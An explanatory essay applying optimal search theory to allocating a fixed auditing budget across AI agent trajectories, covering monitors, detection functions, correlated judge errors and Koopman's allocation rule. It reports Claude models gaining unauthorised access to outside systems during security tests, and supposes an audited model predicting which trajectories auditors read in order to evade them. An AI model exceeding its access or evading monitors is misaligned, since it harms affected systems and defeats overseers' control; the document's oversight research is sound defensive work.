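# Dividing a fixed auditing budget across AI outputs: what optimal search theory says

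## The auditing problem stated as a search problem

Search theory is the branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, that studies how to look for something with limited resources. A searcher has a rough idea of where the object may be, an estimate of how likely a look is to find it, and a fixed amount of effort to spend. The searcher uses the theory to calculate how to divide that effort to make success most likely. Scientists working for the US Navy began developing it in 1942 to find German submarines, and their successors used it to look for wrecks, a lost hydrogen bomb and people adrift at sea.

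Companies that build AI systems have a problem with a similar structure. They increasingly run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that these agents will behave as intended. Someone therefore has to check what the agents did, but there is far more to check than people can read.

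A trajectory is the full record of one AI task, made up of the messages, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results. An audit is a careful check of one output or trajectory, by a person or a trusted model, at a known cost. Because audits are expensive, developers first run a monitor, an automated system that scores outputs or trajectories for signs of misconduct. Monitors are now commonly language models. Their scores rank trajectories by suspicion, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of misconduct until someone has calibrated the scores by comparing them with what audits found.

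A trusted model is an AI model, usually weaker than the one under audit, that its operators believe will not help the audited model misbehave. Operators need separate evidence for that belief. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that companies now rely chiefly on AI monitors to oversee the agents they run internally, and that they often build those monitors from their own unreleased models. It treats as separate claims that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would notice a rogue agent, and that they deserve trust. Companies also run their checks in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response, from probes that read a model's internal activity to automated investigation.

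Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large such a search can be. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed another set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found this set only in August, while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

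Spending ten minutes reading each flagged transcript would have taken people about 1.5 million hours. A more careful first search would still have missed the incident, because it lay outside the area searched. The delay also has consequences outside the company, because legal duties to report an incident begin only when the developer knows about it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) observed.

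Suppose a developer runs two million trajectories a month. Its monitor scores all of them, but its staff can audit only 400. Suppose also that the model did something seriously wrong in exactly one trajectory. Auditors who pick at random have one chance in 5,000 of even opening the right record. Whether they do better depends on which 400 they choose, and search theory studies how to make that choice.

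### Where the theory came from

The Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group began its research on 1 April 1942, according to *ORG Summary Report 1 DEC 45* (1945), the organisation's own account of its war. That account lists search problems first among the group's research. The group's first technical report, in May, was a preliminary study of the submarine search problem by the physicist Philip Morse, who led the group, and several colleagues. In *Search Theory*, Morse (1974) called the early theory rudimentary but thought it had given the Navy better search plans than the intuitive tactics it replaced.

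Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, brought its studies together in *Search and Screening* (1946); screening means guarding convoys with ships and aircraft. He then set out the theory in three papers in *Operations Research*. According to *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016), one 1956 paper covers the movements of searchers and targets, the other covers detection by sensors, and the 1957 paper covers how best to distribute search effort. Later researchers have worked mostly on this last subject, which is the one relevant to auditing.

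Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) made the subject rigorous and won the Lanchester Prize, awarded for the year's best publication in operations research. Stone had come to the subject through the search for the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which disappeared in May 1968. The Navy asked Stone's colleague Henry Richardson to turn experts' scenarios for the loss into a map of probabilities. According to Samuelson's profile of Stone, *Search Theory*, Stone spent seven weeks on the search ship near the Azores with a slide rule, a book of mathematical tables and a small desktop calculator. The sonar was poor, and the one sensor that worked well, a camera, had a short range. In October the team found the wreck within 200 yards of the map's most probable cell.

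Stone later led his firm's work planning the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, according to a biography published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Searchers eventually recovered the wreckage.

Famous finds are weak evidence for a method, because failed searches are written about less often. A comparison that Stone described to Samuelson is stronger evidence. For a time, crews flying anti-submarine patrols in the Pacific used both a computer planning system based on the theory and the existing manual one. Searches planned with the computer system were about twice as likely to detect their target. This is the developer's own recollection, and Soviet submarines are different targets from wrecks or AI transcripts. Still, the comparison suggests that the mathematics can improve on the plans of experienced planners who have the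 same sensors.

### From charts to transcripts

The version of the search problem that suits auditing divides the search area into cells. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) gives the standard ingredients, each of which has a counterpart in an audit: a prior probability for each cell, a detection function, and a cost for the looks made there.

| Search term | In a search at sea | In an AI audit |
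|---|---|---|
| Target | A wreck or a submarine | A trajectory in which the model misbehaved |
| Cell | A square on the chart | A deployment, a band of suspicion scores or a single trajectory |
| Prior | The probability, before the search, that the wreck lies in the square | The probability, before any audit, that the misconduct lies in the cell |
| Effort | Hours of searching, or length of track | Number of audits, or hours of review |
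| Detection function | The chance that a given number of hours in the right square reveals the wreck | The chance that a given number of audits in the right cell reveals the misconduct |
| Budget | The ship and aircraft time available | All the review hours the developer will pay for |

Write pᵢ for the prior of cell i, zᵢ for the effort spent there and bᵢ(zᵢ) for the detection function. The probability that the whole search succeeds is then

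p₁b₁(z₁) + p₂b₂(z₂) + … + pₙbₙ(zₙ),

and the searcher chooses the efforts z₁ to zₙ to make this sum as large as possible without exceeding the budget. Suppose there are two cells. One holds the target with probability 0.6, and the effort planned there would find it half the time; the other holds it with probability 0.4, and the smaller effort there would find it a quarter of the time. The plan succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. Koopman solved the problem for a particular detection function, and his solution supplies the rule for dividing a fixed budget.

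The detection function gives the probability of noticing the target in a cell, given that the target is there. Even a careful reader can open the right trajectory and miss what is wrong with it. The overlook probability is the chance that one look at the right cell misses the target. If an auditor reports "we read 400 trajectories and found nothing", the developer learns little without an estimate of that probability.

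### What counts as a cell

How a developer divides its outputs into cells for auditing can matter more than anything it does afterwards, whereas the grid in a search at sea is largely a matter of convenience. The hypothetical developer from earlier has two million trajectories and can audit 400. Suppose that a reader who opens the offending trajectory recognises the misconduct four times in five.

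The cells could be deployments. The developer thinks it 60 per cent likely that the misconduct occurred among its internal coding agents, which produced 500,000 of the trajectories. If it uses all 400 audits on a random sample of these, its probability of success is 0.6 × (400 ÷ 500,000) × 0.8, or about 0.04 per cent. The cells could instead be bands of suspicion scores. If the top band contains 2,000 trajectories and has a 0.3 probability of containing the target, auditing 400 of them at random succeeds with probability 0.3 × (400 ÷ 2,000) × 0.8, or 4.8 per cent. If each cell is a single trajectory, the staff can read the 400 with the highest scores. If those account for half of the band's probability, the probability of success rises to 12 per cent.

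These plans use the same readers and budget, so the gain came from the information in the monitor's scores. It disappears if that information is false. If the scores were no better than noise, the top band of 2,000 would hold the target with probability 0.001, and auditing it would succeed about 0.016 per cent of the time, which is worse than the crude plan based on deployments. Finer cells also need more priors, from a handful for deployments to two million for single trajectories, most of them tiny and hard to check. A compromise is to combine deployments and scores, so that one cell might be the top band of scores within the coding deployment.

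The choice of cell also changes what the detection function describes. When a cell is a whole deployment, the function combines the chance of picking the right trajectory with the chance of recognising misconduct in it. When a cell is a single trajectory, the function covers only the chance of recognising misconduct, and extra effort means a longer reading or a second reader.

### Six premises

Direct applications of search theory to AI are scarce. The nearest work comes from economics. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) divides one unit of a researcher's oversight effort between general supervision and human checkpoints at particular stages of AI-assisted research, and derives the best split in closed form. However, it models the quality of the outputs rather than the location of a hidden fault. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies against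 people or firms that respond to incentives, but leaves noisy or partial verification to future work, whereas search theory starts with audits that can miss a fault. Schemes for running a possibly hostile model under supervision also set a share of its outputs to audit.

Whether the classical results carry over to auditing depends on six premises. All six are reasonable, or nearly so, when searching for a wreck on the seabed, but they are open to doubt when auditing an AI system.

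1. The auditor knows the prior. Even at sea this was contentious. Koopman objected to subjective probabilities, while Stone told Samuelson that the theory is hard to apply without them. Richardson, who had built the *Scorpion* map, still counted systematic methods for combining conflicting opinions into a prior among the field's unmet needs in 1986.

2. The auditor knows the detection function, and successive looks are independent. During the war, Morse reports, radar aircraft hunting submarines usually swept a path only a half to a third as wide as the manufacturer had claimed from laboratory measurements. Worn equipment and tired operators made much of the difference. Independence is a separate demand. If one reader misses the misconduct one time in five, two readers both miss it one time in 25 only if the things that fool one do not also tend to fool the other.

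3. Costs and benefits add across cells. The theory charges for each cell separately and sums the results. A reviewer who has just learned how one deployment works will read its next trajectory faster, and will lose time on moving to another. Costs of switching between regions were among the problems that Richardson described as still intractable.

4. There are no false alarms. In the basic model a look either finds the target or finds nothing. Real searchers stop to investigate things that turn out to be harmless, and Morse noted that such pauses dilute the search and delay the discovery. Monitors flag harmless trajectories too, and where misconduct is rare most flags may be of this kind.

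5. There is one target, and the aim is to find it. A developer may instead face dozens of bad trajectories or none, and may want to find them all, or to learn how often they occur. A plan that is best for finding one case need not be best for either of those purposes.

6. The target does not react. A wreck stays where it is whatever the searchers do. Hohzaki explains the early neglect of reacting targets by the submarines of the time, which moved poorly compared with the forces hunting them; as submarines became more mobile, researchers turned to search games, models in which the target chooses where to hide, knowing how the searcher reasons. In 1974 Morse judged that the theory of search for an active evader was only beginning and had yet to reach practice. An AI model that can predict which trajectories its auditors will read may be an evader of this kind.

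## Detection functions: what another hour of review buys

The detection function b(z) is the chance that z units of effort find a target that is in the cell. It starts at zero and cannot exceed one. Its slope matters more than its height when dividing a budget, because the slope measures how much the next hour of review adds. A reviewer who has already spent ten hours on the cell most likely to contain the target may gain more from a first hour in a less likely one.

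Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, calls a detection function regular if it is zero at zero effort and its slope is continuous, positive and strictly decreasing. This means more effort always helps, but each unit helps less than the one before. Hong's formula for the best search plan requires a regular function that someone has derived correctly from physical laws or estimated reliably from repeated tests. No physical law describes how people read transcripts, so auditors have to work out the function's shape from how they sample and read, and then measure the rest.

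### The law of random search

The best-known regular function comes from Koopman's wartime work. Kronz (1971) sets out its assumptions in *Effects of the Response Process in Search Models with False Detections*. The target does not move and is equally likely to be anywhere in a large area A. The searcher, say an aircraft, detects everything within a fixed range and nothing beyond it, so it sweeps a strip of width W. It travels at constant speed along a random path of total length L, made up of long straight legs.

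To see what follows, cut the path into k short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/k, so it passes over the target with probability WL/(kA). If the pieces lie at random and independently of one another, they all miss with probability

(1 − WL/(kA))ᵏ,

which approaches e^(−WL/A) as the pieces get shorter. Let z stand for hours of flying and a for the area swept per hour, as a fraction of A. The detection function is then

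b(z) = 1 − e^(−az).

*Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates* (Nakai, 1987) derives the exponential form of the law of random search without any geometry. If a short stretch of effort dz finds a still-undetected target with probability a·dz, then the probability Q of not having found it changes at the rate dQ/dz = −aQ. Since Q starts at 1, it equals e^(−az). The law therefore holds whenever a searcher's chance of success per unit of effort stays the same after earlier failures. With a = 0.5 per hour, the chance of having found the target is 39 per cent after one hour, 63 after two, 78 after three and 86 after four.

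The same aircraft does better if it flies neighbouring lanes and never covers the same water twice. Its chance of success is then WL/A, which rises linearly to 100 per cent when it has covered the whole area. At that point a random searcher has reached only 63 per cent, and Kronz notes that this difference of 0.368 is the largest possible. Kronz treats the random-search law as a lower bound on the chance of detecting any target that cannot evade the searcher, and expects real searches to come close to it when the sensor can miss targets.

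Auditors can do the equivalent of flying in lanes by keeping a list of what they have read. The list hardly matters at low coverage, because random draws seldom repeat. But after 10,000 random draws from a pool of 10,000 trajectories, auditors without a list would have read only about 63 per cent of the trajectories.

The exponential curve also appears where its original assumptions do not hold. Kronz describes a 1968 experiment in which experienced army personnel stood still and tried to spot a tank in the country around Fort Knox, Kentucky. Their detection times fitted the curve well, though the rate a varied widely with the background and the distance.

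*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's law to checking AI drafts and reports a small experiment in which an AI model checked another model's short financial briefs against company filings. Each defective draft contained one planted wrong figure, and a tool let the reviewer look up one line of the accounts at a time. With 25 defective drafts at each lookup limit, the reviewer caught none with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all with nine, which was enough to check every line.

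Lijo found that an exponential fitted these results slightly better than a straight line. The fit is still rough, with the curve giving about 28, 62 and 95 per cent for one, three and nine lookups. Returns diminished at first because the reviewer began with the most suspicious place. The reviewer's single lookup landed on a revealing line 32 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a random lookup. Returns did not keep diminishing as the exponential requires, because a reviewer can reach the end of a brief, while a random search of an ocean has no such end point.

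### One bad trajectory or twenty

Many audits follow neither curve. Take a cell of N trajectories, exactly one of them bad. Auditors read n of these, chosen at random without repeats, and a reader who opens the bad one recognises it with probability q. The sample includes the bad trajectory with probability n/N, so

b(n) = qn/N.

The chance of success rises linearly with the number of audits, so the 500th audit adds as much as the first. With N = 10,000, n = 500 and q = 0.9, the chance is 4.5 per cent, and doubling the audits to 1,000 raises it to 9 per cent.

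If the cell holds m bad trajectories and finding any one of them counts as success, the audit fails only if it misses all m. Its chance of success is about

1 − (1 − qn/N)ᵐ.

For m = 20 and the same 500 audits, that comes to 60 per cent. The next 500 audits add only 25 points.

| Audits out of 10,000 | One bad trajectory | Twenty bad trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 85% |
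| 2,000 | 18% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 36% | over 99.9% |

When qn/N is small, the second formula is close to 1 − e^(−mqn/N), which is the law of random search with a = mq/N. A developer worried about both repeated misconduct and single acts therefore needs two curves, an exponential for the first and a straight line for the second.

The formula for twenty bad trajectories also assumes that a reader has an independent chance of recognising each one. If all twenty use the same trick, a reader who cannot recognise it will miss every one. Suppose that q = 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the readers can recognise this trick. The chance of success with 500 audits drops only from 60 to 58 per cent, but it cannot exceed 90 per cent even if the readers audit every trajectory.

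These shapes lead to opposite advice about dividing a budget. Suppose there are 100 audits to divide between two cells of 1,000 trajectories each, with q = 0.9. The first cell contains the misconduct with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If there is one bad trajectory, each audit in the first cell adds 0.054 percentage points to the chance of finding it, and each audit in the second adds 0.036. Earlier audits change neither figure, so the first cell remains the better choice until the auditors have read all of it. Using all 100 audits there succeeds with probability 5.4 per cent, against 4.5 per cent for an even split.

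Now suppose there are twenty bad trajectories, all in one of the two cells. Auditing only the first cell finds at least one with probability 51 per cent, and splitting the audits evenly raises that to 60 per cent. Fifty audits of the first cell would probably have found a bad trajectory if they were there, so the next fifty are more likely to find one in the other cell. The best split, given by Koopman's rule for dividing a budget, puts a few more audits in the more likely cell.

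Both calculations assume that auditors can put any number of audits in any cell. That is a strong assumption for a search at sea. Kronz points out that Koopman's model of dividing effort implies a sensor with almost no range and unlimited mobility. Auditors come closer to this than ships do, since they can open any transcript immediately.

Koopman's model assumes a sensor with almost no range, which may suit auditors less well. An agent's transcript can contain traces of what another agent did, such as a strange file or an altered permission, so reading one transcript sometimes exposes another agent's misconduct. *An Optimal Distribution of Searching Effort Relaxing the Assumption of Local Effectiveness* (Iida, Hohzaki and Sakamoto, 2002) extends the model to sensors that can detect a target near the point searched. Auditors could use such a model for groups of agents that work on the same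 files.

### When a short reading finds nothing

So far we have treated an audit as a fixed unit, but auditors also have to decide how long to spend on each output. The benefit of each extra minute may rise before it falls, because a reviewer who spends one minute on a long coding task may not yet know what the user asked for, let alone whether the agent did something else.

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, studied this problem for people watching surveillance cameras. Following models from cognitive psychology, they made the probability of a correct decision an S-shaped function f(t) of the time t spent on it, which stays low at first, climbs steeply around some critical time and then levels off. They proved that a person with total time T and many identical tasks should choose the number m that maximizes m·f(T/m), spend T/m on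 each of m tasks, and drop the rest. If returns diminish from the first minute, the person should divide the time equally among all the tasks.

Suppose a reviewer has one hour and twenty equally suspicious transcripts, one of which is bad. Let the chance of recognising the bad one after reading it for t minutes be 1/(1 + e^(5−t)), which is 12 per cent at three minutes, 50 per cent at five and 88 per cent at seven. If a manager asks for "at least a quick look at everything", the reviewer can spend three minutes on each transcript and has a 12 per cent chance of finding the bad one. Reading nine transcripts for six minutes and forty seconds each, and skipping the rest, raises that chance to 38 per cent.

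When there are enough outputs to review, the best reading time is the t that maximizes f(t)/t, the chance of recognition per minute. Once reviewers use that time for every output, the number of audits can again measure effort, and the detection function is again a straight line. The S-shape comes from studies of simple choices between two alternatives, so a developer would have to measure the critical time for a long transcript.

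When a detection function has a threshold, planning one step at a time can also lower the chance of success. Kronz gives an example, restated here in minutes, with two boxes that are equally likely to hold the target. If the target is in the first box, the chance of finding it rises evenly to certainty over 60 minutes. If it is in the second, 30 minutes of searching is certain to find it and anything less finds nothing. A searcher with 20 minutes should spend them all on the first box, but one with 30 should spend them all on the second, for a 50 per cent chance of success. A searcher who has already spent 20 minutes on the first box and then receives another 10 can reach only 25 per cent. This never happens when the functions rise with diminishing returns, because the best plan for a small budget is also the beginning of the best plan for a larger one.

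### Second looks and blind spots

Developers can also spend extra effort on a second reader. Suppose one reader misses a bad trajectory 40 per cent of the time. If a second reader's misses are independent of the first's, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and a third independent reader reduces this to 6.4 per cent.

But suppose that 30 of those 40 percentage points are cases this kind of reviewer can never detect, perhaps because the damage happened outside the transcript or the reviewer does not know that the command is dangerous. The other 70 per cent of cases are detectable, and a single look misses 10 points of them, or one in seven. A second look misses one in seven of those 10 points, or about 1.4. The total miss rate falls from 40 to about 31 per cent, and further looks can never bring it below 30.

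If a share c of cases is visible and each look catches a visible case with probability r, the detection function for k looks is c(1 − (1 − r)ᵏ). Its continuous version, c(1 − e^(−y)) for effort y, appears in a remark by Hong. This function is regular, meaning its slope is always positive and always falling, so the classical formulas apply, but even unlimited effort succeeds only with probability c.

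A developer can distinguish the two situations by having a second reviewer check the cases that the first one missed, since a single look has a miss rate of 40 per cent in both. If the second reviewer catches 60 per cent of those cases, the looks behave as independent. If it catches about 21 per cent, most of the misses come from a shared blind spot.

### Do different models miss different things?

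Using a different model for the second look helps more if the two models make different mistakes, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models from different companies often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

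Answering exam questions is not reviewing, but models used as judges show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

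n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For the nine judges it gives 2.18. The first five already provided 1.96, and at that correlation no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6.

This figure measures how much information a vote gives the developer on average. An audit may work differently. If any reviewer's alarm triggers an investigation, a bad trajectory goes undetected only when every reviewer misses it. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On that evidence, adding eight models to a single judge reduces total failure from about 32 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is useful but still leaves a failure rate that is not negligible. Investigating every alarm also means investigating every reviewer's false alarms.

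More capable judges also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

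If two reviewers each miss a share p of cases and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss a given case with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, that is about 4.8 per cent, compared with 0.64 per cent if the reviewers were independent. A second leading model therefore catches less than half of the cases the first one misses, whereas it would catch more than nine-tenths of them with uncorrelated errors.

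Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six alone. The mixed panel was more accurate than the three leading models on one data set but less accurate on another, where it was right 91.5 per cent of the time and they were right 93.3 per cent of the time. A weak reviewer makes different mistakes partly because it makes more of them. The one study here that concerns monitors, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), likewise concludes that the skill of an ensemble's members matters more than whether they come from different model families.

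Even a different kind of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and finds that the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Possible causes include literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters whose answers were treated as correct. The last cause matters in all such studies, because where people disagree, some of the models' "shared errors" may be a reasonable minority view.

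None of these tasks involves searching long transcripts for misconduct, so the exact correlations will not transfer. A developer can estimate its own correlations using cases whose true status it already knows. Hossain and colleagues' adaptive methods needed about 100 trusted labels. They also warn against relying on the average correlation alone. In a controlled test, they changed the reference answers so that a vulnerable group of judges was wrong together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

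### How people's detection changes with time

Much less is known about human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 proposal to make AI companies' review more transparent, observes that the efficacy of the human layer "remains overlooked", although people are the last check on what automated monitors miss. The most useful input to an audit plan would be a curve showing how often people catch misconduct after ten, thirty and sixty minutes of reading, similar to what the Fort Knox experiment measured for tanks.

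Records of ordinary code review offer indirect evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents. It compares each person's earlier reviews with their later ones and reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. If scrutiny does decline, a reviewer finds less in the hundredth hour than in the first, and the detection function depends on the reviewer's history as well as on the time spent. But rising approval doesn't show that reviewers are missing more faults, since the agents may have improved, and without known faults in the code nobody can tell how many the reviewers overlooked.

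The effort reviewers make may also differ from the hours a developer pays for. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers. In one set of drafts, 30 per cent contained a wrong figure, and reviewers who knew this rate let none through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5 per cent of briefs. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewers repeated that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so errors survived because reviewers made less effort, not because they lacked the ability to correct them.

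That result comes from one model whose prompt stated the costs of checking, and Lijo stresses that it shows nothing directly about people. Still, it suggests a mistake that audit planners could easily make, which is to rely on a detection function measured when reviewers expect to find faults. That function may greatly overstate their chance of finding a fault in a month when they expect none.

### When nobody knows the detection rate

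The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how a wrong detection rate can affect a search. Each of the aircraft's two recorders carried a beacon meant to send an acoustic signal under water. For 31 days in 2009, ships listened for the beacons and heard nothing. Stone's team later had to decide how far to lower the probability that the wreckage lay in the area the ships had covered.

In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash and the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The probability of detecting at least one of the two beacons was then 0.92 if they survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The team gave the second case three-quarters of the weight and used 0.77.

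Both beacons had probably failed, and the wreck lay in water that the ships had searched thoroughly. The team had doubts about the beacons, so it had also drawn a second map on the assumption that neither had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated one joint distribution for the failure of the beacons and the location of the wreck.

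Suppose misconduct is equally likely to be in deployment A or deployment B, and the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the review method cannot detect this sort of misconduct. If the method can detect it, each pass over the right deployment has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The first pass over the right deployment therefore succeeds with probability 0.72. Reviewers make two passes over A and find nothing. If the developer treats the passes as independent, each with a 0.72 chance of success, the probability that the misconduct is in A falls to 7 per cent. If the developer instead updates the probabilities of where the misconduct is and whether the method works together, the probability that it is in A falls only to 17 per cent, and the probability that the method cannot detect it rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Treating the passes as independent would lead the developer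 to give up on A too soon and to keep trusting the method.

Stone and colleagues used two other precautions that would suit auditors. They capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They also allowed a 70 per cent chance that the aircraft search of the surface, which had gone almost six days without seeing debris, had been ineffective for unknown reasons.

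A search that finds nothing doesn't on its own show whether the cell is empty or the reviewer is missing flaws, but planted cases can test the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring a miss rate, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The number of planted cases needed is manageable. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate is about 78 to 97 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in twenty would require them to catch every one of about 60 cases.

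Planted cases still make review look more effective than it is if they are easier to spot than real ones, and their writers can include only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. Planted cases give a much better estimate of r in the formula for repeated looks than of c, the share of real cases that reviewers can see at all.

Planting cases, training reviewers and building better tools all take time that reviewers could spend searching. Nakai worked out when improving detection is worth that time. In his model, the searcher divides a fixed amount of time between searching and raising the detection rate, and the best plan is to finish all the improvement before searching. Suppose there is only one cell and improvement raises the rate at a constant or diminishing speed. The searcher should then skip improvement if the total time is less than the present rate divided by the speed at which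 improvement raises it.

Suppose reviewers find misconduct at a rate of 0.1 per hour without training, and each hour of training adds 0.02 to that rate. With 25 hours available, the best plan spends ten on training and fifteen on searching, which raises the chance of success from 92 to 99 per cent. Training helps only if more than five hours are available in total, so with four hours, any training would lower the chance of success. In Nakai's model, the searcher knows in advance how much each hour of improvement will add. A developer would also have to learn that from planted cases, by testing reviewers before and after the training.

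## The rule for dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has estimated a prior and a detection function for each deployment, and can pay for a fixed number of review hours. None of these three plans is best in general: putting all the hours into the deployment with the highest prior, splitting them evenly, or dividing them in proportion to the priors.

In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) addressed the general question of how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. Koopman (1957) gives the solution for search. According to Hohzaki, "Koopman's problem" is now considered an original problem of the wider field of resource allocation.

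### Equal returns at the margin

Take n cells. Cell i holds the target with probability pᵢ, and reviewers working there follow the law of random search with a detection rate of aᵢ per hour. The developer has Z hours and chooses the hours z₁ to zₙ, none of them negative, to maximise

p₁(1 − e^(−a₁z₁)) + … + pₙ(1 − e^(−aₙzₙ)), with z₁ + … + zₙ = Z.

After zᵢ hours in cell i, a little more time there adds to the chance of success at the rate pᵢaᵢe^(−aᵢzᵢ) per hour. If this rate is higher in one cell than in another that receives hours, the developer can do better by moving a few minutes from the second to the first. In the best plan, therefore, every cell that receives hours has the same rate, L, and every cell that receives none has a starting rate, pᵢaᵢ, no higher than L.

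The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this argument into a formula. It subtracts L times the total hours from the sum above and sets the slope in each cell to zero, so that pᵢaᵢe^(−aᵢzᵢ) = L. Solving for the hours gives

zᵢ = (1/aᵢ) ln(pᵢaᵢ/L), or zero where that is negative.

The remaining task is to find the L at which the hours add up to Z. A higher L means fewer hours in every cell, so a computer can try a value, check whether the total is above or below Z, and adjust L.

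L, measured in probability per hour, converts hours of review into an equivalent amount of probability. Richardson uses this idea, which he credits to Hugh Everett, in a short proof that covers detection functions of any shape. Suppose the developer chooses the hours in each cell to maximise the chance of success there minus L times those hours. Let this plan succeed with probability D* using C* hours, and let any other plan succeed with probability D using C hours. Because the first plan maximises this difference in every cell, D* − LC* is at least D − LC. If the other plan uses no more hours than the first, then D cannot exceed D*. A company could apply the rule by giving all its review teams the same L. With diminishing returns, each team would keep reviewing until the next hour was expected to add less than L to the probability of success.

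Some cells get no hours because even the first hour there is worth less than an hour spent elsewhere. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the threshold for two regions of different sizes. At sea, the detection rate is inversely proportional to a region's area, so the searcher should start where the probability per square mile is highest, which may not be the region with the highest total probability. The same holds for random sampling of transcripts. If two deployments would contain the same number of bad trajectories, an auditor should sample one with a prior of 0.1 and 20,000 trajectories before one with a prior of 0.6 and 500,000, because its probability per trajectory is about four times as high.

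When two cells each have a detection rate of 1 per hour and priors p and 1 − p, Hong shows that the searcher should spend the first ln(p/(1 − p)) hours on the more likely cell and split any further time evenly between the two. This initial period is 24 minutes at p = 0.6, 2.2 hours at p = 0.9, and 4.6 hours at p = 0.99.

### Three deployments and two hours

Suppose misconduct occurred in one of three deployments, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The detection rate is 1 per hour in each deployment, and reviewers have two hours in total to search.

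The first deployment starts with a return of 0.6 per hour, twice that of the second. Reviewers should work only on the first until its return falls to 0.3, which takes ln 2, or 0.69 hours. They should then divide the remaining 1.31 hours equally between the first two deployments, which brings the totals to 1.35 and 0.65 hours. Both then have a return of 0.156 per hour. The third would return only 0.1 per hour, so it gets no time unless the budget exceeds 2.89 hours.

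The probability of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−1.35)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−0.65)), or 0.588. The simpler plans do worse:

| Plan | Hours in each deployment | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman's rule | 1.35, 0.65, 0 | 0.588 |
| In proportion to the priors | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Everything in the first | 2, 0, 0 | 0.519 |
| Even split | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.487 |

If the reviewers find nothing in the two hours, the first two deployments each have a 0.38 probability of containing the misconduct, and the third has a 0.24 probability. When detection rates are equal, the best plan always leaves the searched deployments equally likely to contain it, because otherwise the reviewers should have spent more time on the likelier one.

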